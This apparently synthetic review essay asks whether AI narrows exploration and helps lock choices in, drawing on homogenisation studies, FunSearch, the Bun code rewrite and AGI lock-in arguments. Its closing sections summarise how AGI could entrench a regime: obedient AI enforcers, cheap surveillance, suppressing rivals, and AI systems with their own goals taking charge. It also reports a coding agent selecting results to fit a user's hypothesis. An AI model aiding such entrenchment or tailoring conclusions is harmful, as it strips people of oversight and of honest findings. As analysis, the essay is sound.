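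|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 5% | 92% |
| With AI, same number of attempts | 25 | 7% | 84% |
| With AI, twice as many attempts | 50 | 7% | 97% |

In the second row, every team benefits from using AI, but the group does worse. In the third row, the extra attempts more than make up for the duplication. To know which row describes a real field, researchers would have to count all the different approaches people try, as well as measure how similar two typical approaches are. Most homogenisation studies measure only the similarity.

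### Evidence that AI can widen the search

The strongest contrary evidence comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) later used a superhuman Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, players made better decisions and more often made moves that had not been seen before. Novelty also became associated with better play.

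A Go player can try a strange move at home and learn from a program within seconds how much it helps or hurts. Before these programs, finding out might have taken years of tournament games, with a risk of losing each one. A chatbot that suggests a plot idea gives no comparable feedback on it. In the toy model's terms, AI shortened the evaluation lag in Go as well as speeding up the search. This may be why it encouraged experiment there, although the study can't isolate that cause because every professional got access to the programs at roughly the same time.

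Players can make more new moves without their play becoming more varied. If all the leading players switched to a style that the programs favoured, they would produce many unfamiliar moves for a while even as their games grew more alike. The result is therefore clear evidence that AI moved professionals away from established practice, but weaker evidence that they now explore more widely as a group. Go also has an agreed test of success, so it is less harmful for players to converge on a strong move than for people to converge on an untested policy.

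In some experiments with ordinary users, AI has made ideas within groups more varied. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues asked more than 800 people in over 40 countries to brainstorm after seeing ideas from earlier participants, ChatGPT or both. When a large share of the examples came from AI, the group's ideas were more diverse, and their diversity grew faster. Individual ideas were no more creative, and a small share of AI examples had no clear effect.

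How people get suggestions seems to matter too. In *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026), researchers had an AI take on ten personas and generate 300 story plots. People who received these plots wrote stories about as varied as those of people without AI, and there was some evidence of greater variety among people who received a single plot. Taking ideas from AI therefore doesn't have to make people's work more alike. But someone had to set up the ten personas, and most chatbot users have no reason to do that, since variety mostly benefits the group.

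### How users and a chatbot could convince each other

A modest loss of variety would be more serious if it reinforced itself. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe how that could happen. Companies train chatbots partly on what people say and prefer. The chatbots' answers then influence users, whose changed opinions enter the next round of training. Users treat the answers as independent confirmation, although the answers partly echo their own views. Companies then train on users' opinions as if they were fresh evidence, even though the chatbots helped shape them.

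In the formal model, one AI and *N* − 1 people estimate an unknown number. In every round, each person makes a new measurement with some random error and combines what they have measured so far with the AI's estimate. The AI combines the estimates of all the people. It gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, while a weight of 0.1 means treating ten measurements' worth of evidence as one. The whole group becomes permanently confident in a wrong answer if

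(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With *N* = 101, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Suppose each of the 100 users has made one measurement and the weights are exactly 0.1. The AI counts their beliefs as ten measurements in total, and each user then counts the AI's belief as one. The original evidence has returned to each user at full strength, as though it were new. With weights of 0.12, it returns as 1.44 measurements, and after ten rounds as about 38. Later measurements are amplified too, but the early ones have had longer to grow, so new evidence never outweighs them. With weights of 0.08, the evidence returns 36 per cent weaker each round, and new measurements eventually correct any early error.

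As in Arthur's model of adoption, small early accidents can decide the outcome, but here nobody gains from agreeing with anyone else. The threshold depends on trust and numbers rather than on how fast the loop runs, but speed could still affect what the group locks in to. If a company retrained its model ten times as often while people gathered evidence at the old pace, the group would become confident after far fewer measurements.

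Qiu and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't make lock-in certain even for chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, because people scale down their trust as groups grow. They say a poll of five million may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI gives each user a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), so that all of them together count as much as one person, the condition for lock-in becomes λ₂ > 1, which means users would have to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns from sources other than its users, both of which could break the loop.

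To see how the loop might work in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small LLM, to simulate 100 people. Each held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. Another copy of the model played an expert authority, which summarised everyone's opinions and sent the summary back. The simulated people then revised their views, trusting the authority as much as their instructions told them to. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In a debate about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average moved from near the middle to around 0.9.

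This shows that the loop can eliminate disagreement, but the set-up made agreement likely. The simulated people were copies of one model, were told to consult the authority, and never received new outside evidence. Qiu and colleagues want more realistic simulations in which people see evidence as well as the authority's opinion.

### What the chatbot records show

They also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. A set of messages counted as diverse if two concepts picked at random from it usually lay on distant branches. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

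The diversity of these moral and political concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues included concepts of every kind, diversity fell for both groups. They suggest that users may have learned to use the models' versatility, which would increase diversity, and that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other. They don't think moving work between models can account for the large difference on moral and political concepts.

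The hypothesis also predicts that diversity will start to fall faster when a company replaces a model with a version trained on newer human data. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three replacements in the records. Other measures mostly agreed, but the results for the last GPT-3.5 update were mixed. Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1 per cent of users, allowing for differences between individuals. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

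Three updates are a small sample, and a new version can change how people use the chatbot for reasons unrelated to a feedback loop. It might refuse more requests or be better at particular tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and describe their evidence as preliminary. The records contain what people typed into a chatbot, which is a poor guide to what they believe. Someone who asks only for help with tax forms may hold the same political views as before.

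### From less variety to lock-in

None of these studies measures lock-in, which concerns how likely different long-run outcomes remain. Even a reliable finding that AI reduces variety would not show that it causes lock-in. A group may lose variety because it has tested several options and found the best one, which is how transient diversity should end. It may also try a narrower range of things for a few years, then widen the range again when a better tool arrives. And a group can be locked in while its work looks varied. For example, a town might keep changing its timetables without reconsidering its ticketing or doors.

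The closest evidence of lock-in comes from De Rooij and Biskjaer, who report signs that homogenisation may persist after people stop working with AI. This is worth following up, but a habit of thought that lingers after an experiment is far from evidence that a society can't change course.

Researchers could test the connection by assigning whole groups, instead of individuals, to different conditions. Suppose sixty groups work for several months on a problem that has many local optima, and only the researchers know the best solution. Twenty groups have no AI, twenty have a model that stays the same, and twenty have a model that the researchers regularly retrain on that group's work. Halfway through, the researchers withdraw the AI from some groups and give every group good evidence for a better approach.

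If groups that had used AI then became as varied as the others and switched just as readily, the earlier loss of variety would have been temporary. The result would look much more like lock-in if the groups with retrained models kept their old answers longest, especially if chance differences in the first few weeks had led them to different answers. The researchers could also retrain some models daily and others monthly, with every group making the same number of trials, to test whether more frequent retraining entrenches answers even when people search just as much.

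Smaller experiments could also improve on the current evidence. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run randomised trials with their own users, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers. Both methods would make it easier to identify causes, but neither would easily reproduce separate communities, because people who talk to each other and use the same few models also influence the comparison group.

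## Do AI systems themselves search widely?

How widely AI systems search depends on how people set them up. When researchers have asked them for new ideas, the systems have mostly stayed close to the papers they started from. Programs that combine an LLM with automatic scoring and several separate lines of search have made discoveries, but so far only on problems where a computer can score the answers.

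### Ideas from five starting papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, analysed 219,655 research ideas from AI agents in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. Each run started from the titles and abstracts of five related papers. The researchers used five LLMs and five set-ups. The simplest set-up made a single request, while in the most elaborate, agents proposed, criticised and ranked rival hypotheses in a tournament. Every set-up except the simplest could look up other papers available at the time. The prompts in every set-up called for novel ideas, and one required ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

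Tang and Yang compared the spread of the AI ideas with that of human papers in the same research area, measuring the distances between texts much as Hao and colleagues did. For the other three measures, they used later human papers that cited at least one of the five starting papers.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
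| Average distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

AI ideas were on average 7.5 per cent closer together than human papers were. Combining LLMs hardly widened the spread, because ideas from different LLMs were still only 0.570 apart on average. Mathematics was the only field where the AI ideas were not closer together than the human papers.

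AI ideas also strayed about a fifth less from the starting papers than later human work did, but this comparison probably favours the humans. The agents received all five papers as their topic, whereas a human paper needed to cite only one of them, perhaps just for a technique. The human papers were also finished work, so the researchers had time to change direction after surprising results.

Keywords and citations measure breadth less well. The next year's most common keywords reflect what most scientists went on to study, so an agent that found a promising but neglected topic would score badly. The citation score for an AI idea is the average for the 20 human papers closest to it. When Tang and Yang tested this score on human papers, it only weakly predicted how often other scientists cited those papers, with a correlation of about 0.16.

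Most of the ideas came from fairly small open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). GPT-5.4, the only leading commercial model in the study, accounted for 2,400 of the 232,800 runs, all based on papers from 2022. Its ideas had the smallest spread of any model's, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. However, they were in areas that scientists cited about as often as the human work.

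### Are the missing ideas any good?

*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) reports that AI misses good ideas that people come up with, so its narrower range of ideas could do harm. These gaps persisted across 66 models, and having people work with AI did not fill them.

In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026), the AI systems' scientific theories similarly clustered around a common core, while the human theories included more outliers. Combining predictions also helped humans more than AI systems, partly because people made more varied errors.

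If ten forecasters each have a typical error of 10 points and their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of about 3 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average's typical error is still about 7 points. Asking ten similar models may therefore provide much less information than asking ten scientists, even if each model is as accurate as each scientist.

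It is not yet clear how similar different models are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines the evidence that models give much the same answers to open-ended requests.

### Many methods, the same question

Tang and Yang also checked which parts of each AI idea were new. Of the ideas, 90.4 per cent included a method absent from the five starting papers, but only 10.5 per cent included a new research question. The first figure overstates novelty, since a well-known method counts as new if those five papers don't use it. The second is hard to judge without a matching figure for human papers, because most scientists also work on existing questions.

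Still, the gap between the two figures helps explain why another study seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave agents the fixed question of whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy. Earlier, 73 human teams had analysed the same survey data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

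The researchers ran the agents Claude Code (using Anthropic's model Opus 4.7) and Codex (using OpenAI's GPT-5.5) 20 times each and compared the runs with 20 randomly chosen human teams. The agents decided which countries, years and survey questions to use, how to measure immigration, and which statistical models to fit. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for the human teams.

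No agent's analysis matched any human analysis on all 174 recorded choices, but the results were mostly similar. In all three groups, most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The number of estimates makes Codex look more varied than it was. Two Codex analyses typically shared 70 per cent of their choices, compared with about 45 per cent for two human analyses or two by Claude Code. Only 10 per cent of Claude Code's runs and 5 per cent of Codex's included Eastern Europe, while 25 per cent of the human teams included it.

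An agent can try many methods without considering many ideas, because it can answer the same question in many ways. In the bus town, an analyst could use fifty methods to test whether spreading out the stops would improve the current service. All fifty might correctly show that it wouldn't. Their agreement would make the answer more reliable, but it wouldn't lead anyone to the service that combines spread-out stops with prepayment and all-door boarding.

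Trying many methods also gives an agent more results to choose from when it reports a conclusion. When Alizadeh and colleagues told agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, the agents' estimates and conclusions barely changed. In another test, they told the agents to select the results that best fitted that hypothesis. Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although its estimates had hardly changed. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5. A wide search is therefore of little use if instructions can easily change the agent's conclusion.

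### How search programs avoid settling early

Programmers can build variety into a search instead of relying on an LLM to supply it. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind. One of its tasks was the cap set problem, which is to find the most points someone can choose from a grid with three positions in each dimension without any three lying in a line. Large sets are hard to find, but a computer can check one quickly.

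FunSearch works as follows:

1. People write a scoring program and a simple first attempt at a solution.
2. FunSearch copies the first attempt into several separate populations, called islands.
3. It picks an island at random, takes two of its programs, favouring high scorers, and asks an LLM for a better version.
4. It runs the new program. If the program fails, FunSearch discards it, and otherwise stores it on the same island with its score.
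5. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the islands, judged by the best program on each. It restarts each one with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

If one island gets stuck at a local optimum, the others can keep improving and eventually replace it, whereas a search with only one population would stall. Keeping the islands apart also preserves variety, much as the breaks did in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment.

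FunSearch also borrows the idea of temperature from simulated annealing. Within an island, it groups programs whose scores match on every test, then picks a group with a probability proportional to e^(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the group's overall score and *T* is the temperature. A group that scores 2 points more than another is 2.7 times as likely to be picked at a temperature of 2, and about 55 times as likely at 0.5. The temperature falls as the island collects programs, so FunSearch increasingly favors high-scoring groups. The temperature regularly jumps back up, which makes weaker groups more likely to be picked, and then starts falling again.

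The restarts, by contrast, happen every four hours, however many programs the LLM has written. If the LLM wrote programs ten times faster, each island would get ten times as many attempts between restarts. If the restarts came ten times as often instead, FunSearch would be more likely to discard a promising island that improved slowly at first. As in the toy model of search and commitment, the ratio of writing speed to restart frequency matters.

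FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large, so a team that stopped after ten runs would have had about a one-in-four chance of finding one.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that can rewrite hundreds of lines of code and needs thousands of LLM attempts instead of millions. Using Gemini 2.0 models, which are now old, the system matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20 per cent.

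AlphaEvolve combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's creators give few details, but similar systems show how the method works. *RankEvolve* (2026) sorts each island's programs into a grid by their length and how much they differ from the others. A new program competes only with the program already in its square, so a long, unusual program can survive even if a short, conventional one scores higher. According to *RankEvolve*, always building on the best program would quickly stall the search.

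*CodeEvolve* (2025) tested this by replacing the grid with a simple rule that kept the highest scorers. The system could beat AlphaEvolve's results only with the grid. Moving programs between islands also helped, but moving too many reduced variety and could worsen the results.

Novikov and colleagues also found that judging programs on several measures often improved the result on the one measure they cared about. They suggest this is because programs that do well by different standards tend to work in different ways, which gives the LLM more varied examples to build on.

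### When the score is slow or wrong

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best when a computer can score answers efficiently, the score shows how much better one answer is than another, and people can isolate a small part of the program to improve. AlphaEvolve can handle tests that take hours, but Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need experiments done by hand.

Laws and norms rarely meet these conditions. FunSearch needed about a million attempts to get its results. If a town needed six months to judge each bus service and could test ten at once, a million trials would take 50,000 years, and even a thousand would take 50.

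A simulation could score each timetable in seconds, but a wide search would also tend to pick timetables that the simulation overrates. Suppose 1,000 timetables are equally good and the simulation's random errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. The timetable with the highest score will typically look about 16 points better than it is. With only ten timetables, the exaggeration would be about 8 points, so accurate scoring matters more when the search is wider.

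Programs can also exploit flaws in the scoring rule. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent reviews new programs and rejects any that exploit such flaws. A reviewer would find it much harder to spot a law that scores well only because the simulation misrepresents how people behave.

Restarting is also harder for a town than for FunSearch. FunSearch can delete an island of programs without hurting anyone, but a town can't discard its residents. Rules copied from a successful neighbour may fail without the institutions that support them, while FunSearch's best program will run just as well on another island. Residents may also disagree with how success is measured, a problem that doesn't arise with programs.

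### Giving different people different ideas

An AI service could reduce duplication by taking into account what it has already suggested to other users. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, built such a system for researchers. In a small pilot without the system, they had an LLM generate one idea for each of 24 AI researchers, and 4 received an idea that nearly duplicated someone else's.

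In the main test, the system used the publications of 95 AI researchers to write a profile of each one and suggest five ideas. It scored how well each idea fitted the researcher, based on whether they could carry it out, understand the relevant literature and learn something new. It then assigned one idea to each person, choosing at every step the idea with the highest value of

fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest idea already assigned

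Suppose one idea has a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 to an idea someone else already has. Its value is 0.62. Another idea has a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.5. Its value is 0.68, so the system chooses it.

| How the system chose the ideas | Average similarity to the closest other idea |
|---|---|
| One idea from a biography and list of titles | 0.704 |
| The best-fitting of five ideas, chosen separately | 0.663 |
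| One of the same five ideas, chosen with the others in view | 0.608 |

Coordinating the choices lowered the average fit only slightly, from 0.774 to 0.773. However, an LLM judged the fit, and nobody carried out the ideas. Sixteen AI researchers compared small sets of the coordinated ideas with sets from the simplest method, and more often preferred the coordinated sets for coverage, distinctness and quality.

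When Xu and colleagues generated ideas with Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of the less capable Haiku 4.5, and chose each researcher's idea separately, the similarity between ideas rose from 0.663 to 0.689. Together with GPT-5.4's narrow spread in Tang and Yang's study, this suggests that more capable models do not automatically search more widely. But companies had released stronger models than these by October 2026, and the pattern may not hold for them.

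The method also works only if one service records the suggestions everyone else has received. Two researchers who use competing services could still get the same idea, and neither company has an obvious reason to share its suggestions with the other.

### Counting answers and counting approaches

The number of problems an AI system solves doesn't show how widely it searched, since one technique might work on a hundred problems and a much broader search might find only one answer. AlphaEvolve's results on more than 50 problems show that its method is versatile, but not how many different approaches it tried.

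Judging ideas one at a time, as Ding and colleagues did when they scored papers for novelty, has the same weakness. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, recommends measuring the whole collection of ideas instead, for example by its entropy, which is higher when the ideas are spread more evenly across approaches.

Suppose an AI system produces 100 ideas using ten approaches. If each approach accounts for ten ideas, an entropy-based count gives ten effective approaches. If one approach accounts for 91 ideas and each of the other nine accounts for one, the count is about 1.6. Adding another thousand ideas in the same proportions would not change the count.

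## Will AI make settled choices easier to leave, or permanent?

An early mistake does little harm if people can easily undo it. In the toy model, commitment was permanent, but a society that chose blindly and could switch after seeing the results would lose only the years before the switch. AI could make switching easier by doing much of the work, but it could also help whoever is in charge prevent it.

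### Half a million lines in eleven days

The best evidence that AI makes switching easier comes from software. Programmers choose a language early, and every line they write makes it harder to leave. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's AI system Claude to translate 535,496 lines of code from one language, Zig, to another, Rust, in 11 days. The code was for Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Zig requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and their mistakes kept making Bun leak memory or crash. Rust catches many such mistakes before a program runs.

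Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. He says he would never have done it that way, and that until very recently, choosing a language was a "one-way decision" for a project like his.

He first spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude ran at once. One copy translated a file, and two others checked it for errors without having seen the first copy's reasoning. None of the new code worked at first, so Claude fixed the errors and then the failing tests until everything passed.

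Every half-finished version was worse than the old program, much as each partial reform made the bus service worse. AI shortened this temporary loss from a year to less than two weeks. Speed also helps because the old program keeps changing during a rewrite. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a rewrite expected to take nine months can take 18 or more, because engineers have to copy each new feature into the new version.

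But Bun was unusually easy to move. It already had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that worked equally well for the old and new versions. An engineer who knew the code supervised the work and changed the instructions when copies of Claude interfered with one another. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Gergely likewise thinks such a project needs a motivated expert, very good tests and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work.

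Sumner also has an interest in the result, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He reports that the rewrite fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known new ones, all since fixed. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that the same tests had missed plenty of bugs in the old version, so passing them can't prove that the new one is sound. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, so he isn't neutral either, but this objection is fair. Willison (2026) found evidence that the copy of Anthropic's programming tool on his computer was running the new version. This confirms that the translation is in real use, but it doesn't show how many faults remain.

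In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto concluded that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" and increasingly are not. That may be right for well-tested programs, but Sumner deliberately kept Bun's design the same, which let the old program serve as a model for the new one. Escaping a local optimum usually requires a different design, and people who switch to a quite different one have no such model to copy.

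### Less favourable conditions

*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on translating 21 real programs into other languages. The agents worked alone for up to four hours and couldn't see the tests. Their translations passed an average of 91.3 per cent of tests for programs under 10,000 lines, but only 15.3 per cent for programs over 50,000. The first figure covers just three programs, one of them 14 lines long. The agents used older models than Sumner did and had far less time, so the study can't show how much of his success came from the model rather than the tests and supervision.

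When people supervised the work, the savings could be much smaller than Sumner's. *SDAD* (2026) summarises a year-long study at Google in which three developers made 595 changes across 39 migrations, with an LLM writing about three-quarters of the changes. Participants reported that the work took roughly half the usual effort.

The most informative evidence from outside the AI companies comes from the financial data firm Bloomberg. Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*, asked whether AI would let the firm make useful upgrades that had never been urgent enough to do. Their system wrote 2,333 proposed changes and sent them to the teams that owned the programs. At least two months later, the teams had accepted 729 of them.

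| | C++ build system | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 2,039 | 294 |
| Accepted | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the difference to evaluation. Their system could build and test a C++ program before anyone had to look at it. A faulty Python package could pass every automatic check and fail only when its owners ran it, so they had more reason to hesitate. Other differences may have contributed, since the C++ work started earlier and had a part-time engineer helping reviewers. The table also understates the benefit, because owners who rejected a Python change later made the upgrade themselves in 34 of 51 code repositories, and in 14 of those 34 they reused most of the AI's work.

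The study concludes that making a change easier to produce doesn't make it easier for teams to adopt. Each team had to review the change and risk a failure, while the benefits were long-term and spread across the firm. The first person to try an unfamiliar technology faces a similar problem.

### Why cheap switching may not be enough

Bloomberg could in principle order all its teams to switch, but independent organisations also have to coordinate with each other. Suppose 1,000 firms exchange documents in an old format, and each gains 0.1 for every other firm that uses the same format. A new format is worth an extra 20 to each firm that adopts it. Converting a firm's systems costs 50 by hand or 5 with AI.

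| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per firm if all switch | −30 | +15 |
| Gain for a firm that switches alone | −130 | −85 |
| Firms that must switch before the rest want to follow | 650 | 425 |

Before AI, the firms were right to keep the old format. With AI, they would all be better off switching, but none will switch first. Cheaper conversion makes the problem easier to solve because fewer firms have to switch together, but somebody still has to organise them. AI could help more by translating between the formats, so that a firm that switched alone would lose little. Bun avoided the problem because its users could keep working as before.

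Vested interests are a separate obstacle. AI could draft a new United Nations Charter in minutes, but any permanent member of the Security Council could still block it. When a change produces a large enough gain, the winners can pay the losers to accept it, and cheaper switching leaves more money for those payments. But a ruler who would lose power might refuse any payment.

Easier switching may also encourage people to commit sooner, since they expect to be able to leave. Committing sooner makes sense only if the means of leaving remain available. Gergely reports that Claude Fable 5, the model used for the Bun translation, was unavailable for a time because of US export controls. A society that relies on AI to undo its mistakes therefore also depends on whoever controls access to the AI.

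### How AGI could preserve a set of goals

Past rulers who wanted their order to last forever had no way to make it do so. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stop Egyptians worshipping any god but Aten, and the old religion gradually returned after he died. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues identify four things that have destabilised earlier regimes: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour different values, and rebellion. They argue that AGI could make it possible to deal with all four, in roughly these steps:

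1. **Store the goal in a mind as well as in a text.** Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about technologies invented since. An institution could store an AGI that had learned in detail what its founders wanted, then ask it about any new case.
2. **Keep many copies and correct the errors.** Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of getting a particular digit wrong. If the errors are independent, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of eleven about once in 2 billion. Keeping the copies in different places protects them from a local disaster.
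3. **Give the essential work to AI systems that share the goal.** Human soldiers and officials can refuse orders or join a coup. AI systems that reliably shared the institution's goal would not.
4. **Check against the original.** An AI system's goals might shift as it learned, even if its data contained no errors. For an important decision, the institution could restart an unchanged copy of the original, tell it the relevant facts and ask for a ruling. It could brief several copies in different ways and compare their answers. It could also reset everyday systems often and have less experienced copies supervise them.
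5. **Stop rivals from becoming strong enough to interfere.** An institution with overwhelming military and economic power could prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a competing power or settling in space beyond its reach.

The last step could require a great deal of surveillance, but Finnveden and colleagues argue it would be affordable. In 2022, computing power that probably matched a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent, so an AI watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. They cite past falls in computing prices of between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, which would cut this to between $300 and $15,000 a year after ten years. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

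They find the arguments about storing information and keeping power convincing, but are less sure that people could give AI systems the right goals and keep those goals stable. If the goals might still drift, an institution could preserve itself by banning the kinds of philosophy that might cause the drift, or even by halting technological progress, which would end the search for anything better.

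### From ten years to forever

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill adds several other ways today's choices could last. Leaders might live indefinitely, in their own bodies or as digital copies. People might design their successors to share their values, or edit their own minds so that no evidence could change certain beliefs. Disruption might also become rarer if inventors ran out of major discoveries, one power dominated the world, or defence became much easier than attack. If defenders could hold star systems indefinitely, the way space was first divided might never change much.

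Leaders would not need any of these powers at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years likely, then use those 20 years to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Longer terms can make rule permanent only if the risk of losing power also shrinks. If each stage carried a 10 per cent risk, the leaders would have a 48 per cent chance of surviving the first seven stages, or 1,270 years, and would almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved at every stage, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. Permanent rule is plausible if each period in power makes the next one safer, but past rulers have often made new enemies while trying to secure their position.

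MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. If there were only two possible futures, one good and one bad, and they started out equally likely, a fall of a third would be like learning enough to put the odds at about 79 to 21, one way or the other. The estimate is a personal judgement rather than the result of a model, and he says he isn't confident that the events behind it will happen.

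### How strong is the case for permanence?

The argument depends on AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people give them, and nobody yet knows how to build AGI that does this. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that lock-in needs only an easier version of this problem to be solved. The systems wouldn't need to be more capable than humans, and their goals could be slightly off. They could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals. But an institution can't rely on such a ban until it is dominant, and while several powers are still competing, one that spends heavily on checking its systems may fall behind one that doesn't. If nobody solves the problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with goals of their own to end up in charge, so failure would not return the world to normal politics.

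Even if no power becomes dominant, MacAskill thinks that rival powers could lock in an arrangement through treaties that AI systems enforce on both sides, or through a lasting advantage for defenders. Such advantages have been temporary so far, because attackers found ways past castles and trenches. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, asked whether several undying institutions with conflicting values would keep fighting. If they did, natural selection might still change which values survived, even if no institution's values ever changed.

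Hardly any political order has lasted, which also seems to count against permanence. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always ends up in one slot. This shows that a long period of change can end, but not that the current one will. Friction slows a roulette wheel, and the case for permanence needs something that would similarly slow social change. Each of the mechanisms MacAskill suggests is credible on its own, but removing one cause of change may achieve little while the others remain. For example, Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer.

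A procedure for change, such as the voting that Finnveden and colleagues suggest leaving open, could also become permanent. This would be much less worrying than a permanent creed, but its effect would depend on who interpreted the rules. MacAskill compares checking with the original AGI to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution. Madison owned slaves, and if he and his colleagues had kept the last word on what the text meant, later Americans could have held elections as usual and still lacked many of the rights they now have. A procedure for revision therefore keeps a society open only if people can also revise the procedure itself.

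### Is lock-in premature if it comes quickly?

Finnveden and colleagues claim that AGI would make lasting institutions possible. They don't claim that anyone will build them, or that developing AGI faster would make them a mistake. Even if a country spent fifty years developing AGI, a new ruler might then use it to impose his own religion forever.

Speed could still make premature commitment more likely by giving leaders a reason to seek stability. If AI compressed decades of inventions and power struggles into a few years, Finnveden and colleagues expect people in power to want much more stability just to stay safe during their own lifetimes. MacAskill expects leaders to introduce measures such as widespread surveillance, partly to prevent catastrophes like biological attacks. They might do this before anyone had time to judge which values the new system would protect. The point of no return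 could also come before the technology for permanent control exists, if a temporary advantage is enough to secure that control later.

A gradual process could leave more time for judgement. Finnveden and colleagues describe a society that first makes itself safe, then reflects for hundreds of years and fixes its values only as it becomes more confident in them. That society and a permanent dictatorship might begin with the same emergency measures. Speed is therefore most dangerous when leaders introduce powers as temporary, because people have the least time to debate those powers and leaders can use them to prevent the debate.

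## What keeps alternatives alive long enough to be compared?

When a society can't easily undo a choice, it can still delay the choice while people test the options. Suppose a town must choose permanently between options A and B. A is equally likely to be worth 100 or 40, an average of 70, and B is certain to be worth 80. If the town has to choose now, it should take B and get 80. If it can test A first, it will choose A if A is worth 100 and B otherwise. That gives an average of 90, so waiting is better if the delay reduces that average by less than 10.

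Waiting helps only if the test is fairly accurate. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, A is worth only 88 on average after a favourable result, and the gain from waiting falls from 10 to 4. If it is right two-thirds of the time, A is worth 80 after a favourable result, no more than B, so the test is useless. Waiting without testing anything is useless too. The town would also have little reason to wait if it could switch cheaply, because it could adopt A and move to B if A disappointed.

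### Paying for more than one attempt

Competitors tend to crowd into whichever approach looks most promising. A funder can widen the search by paying several teams to try different approaches, as Operation Warp Speed did with vaccines. Some of the money goes to approaches that fail, which is easiest to justify when a single success would cover the loss.

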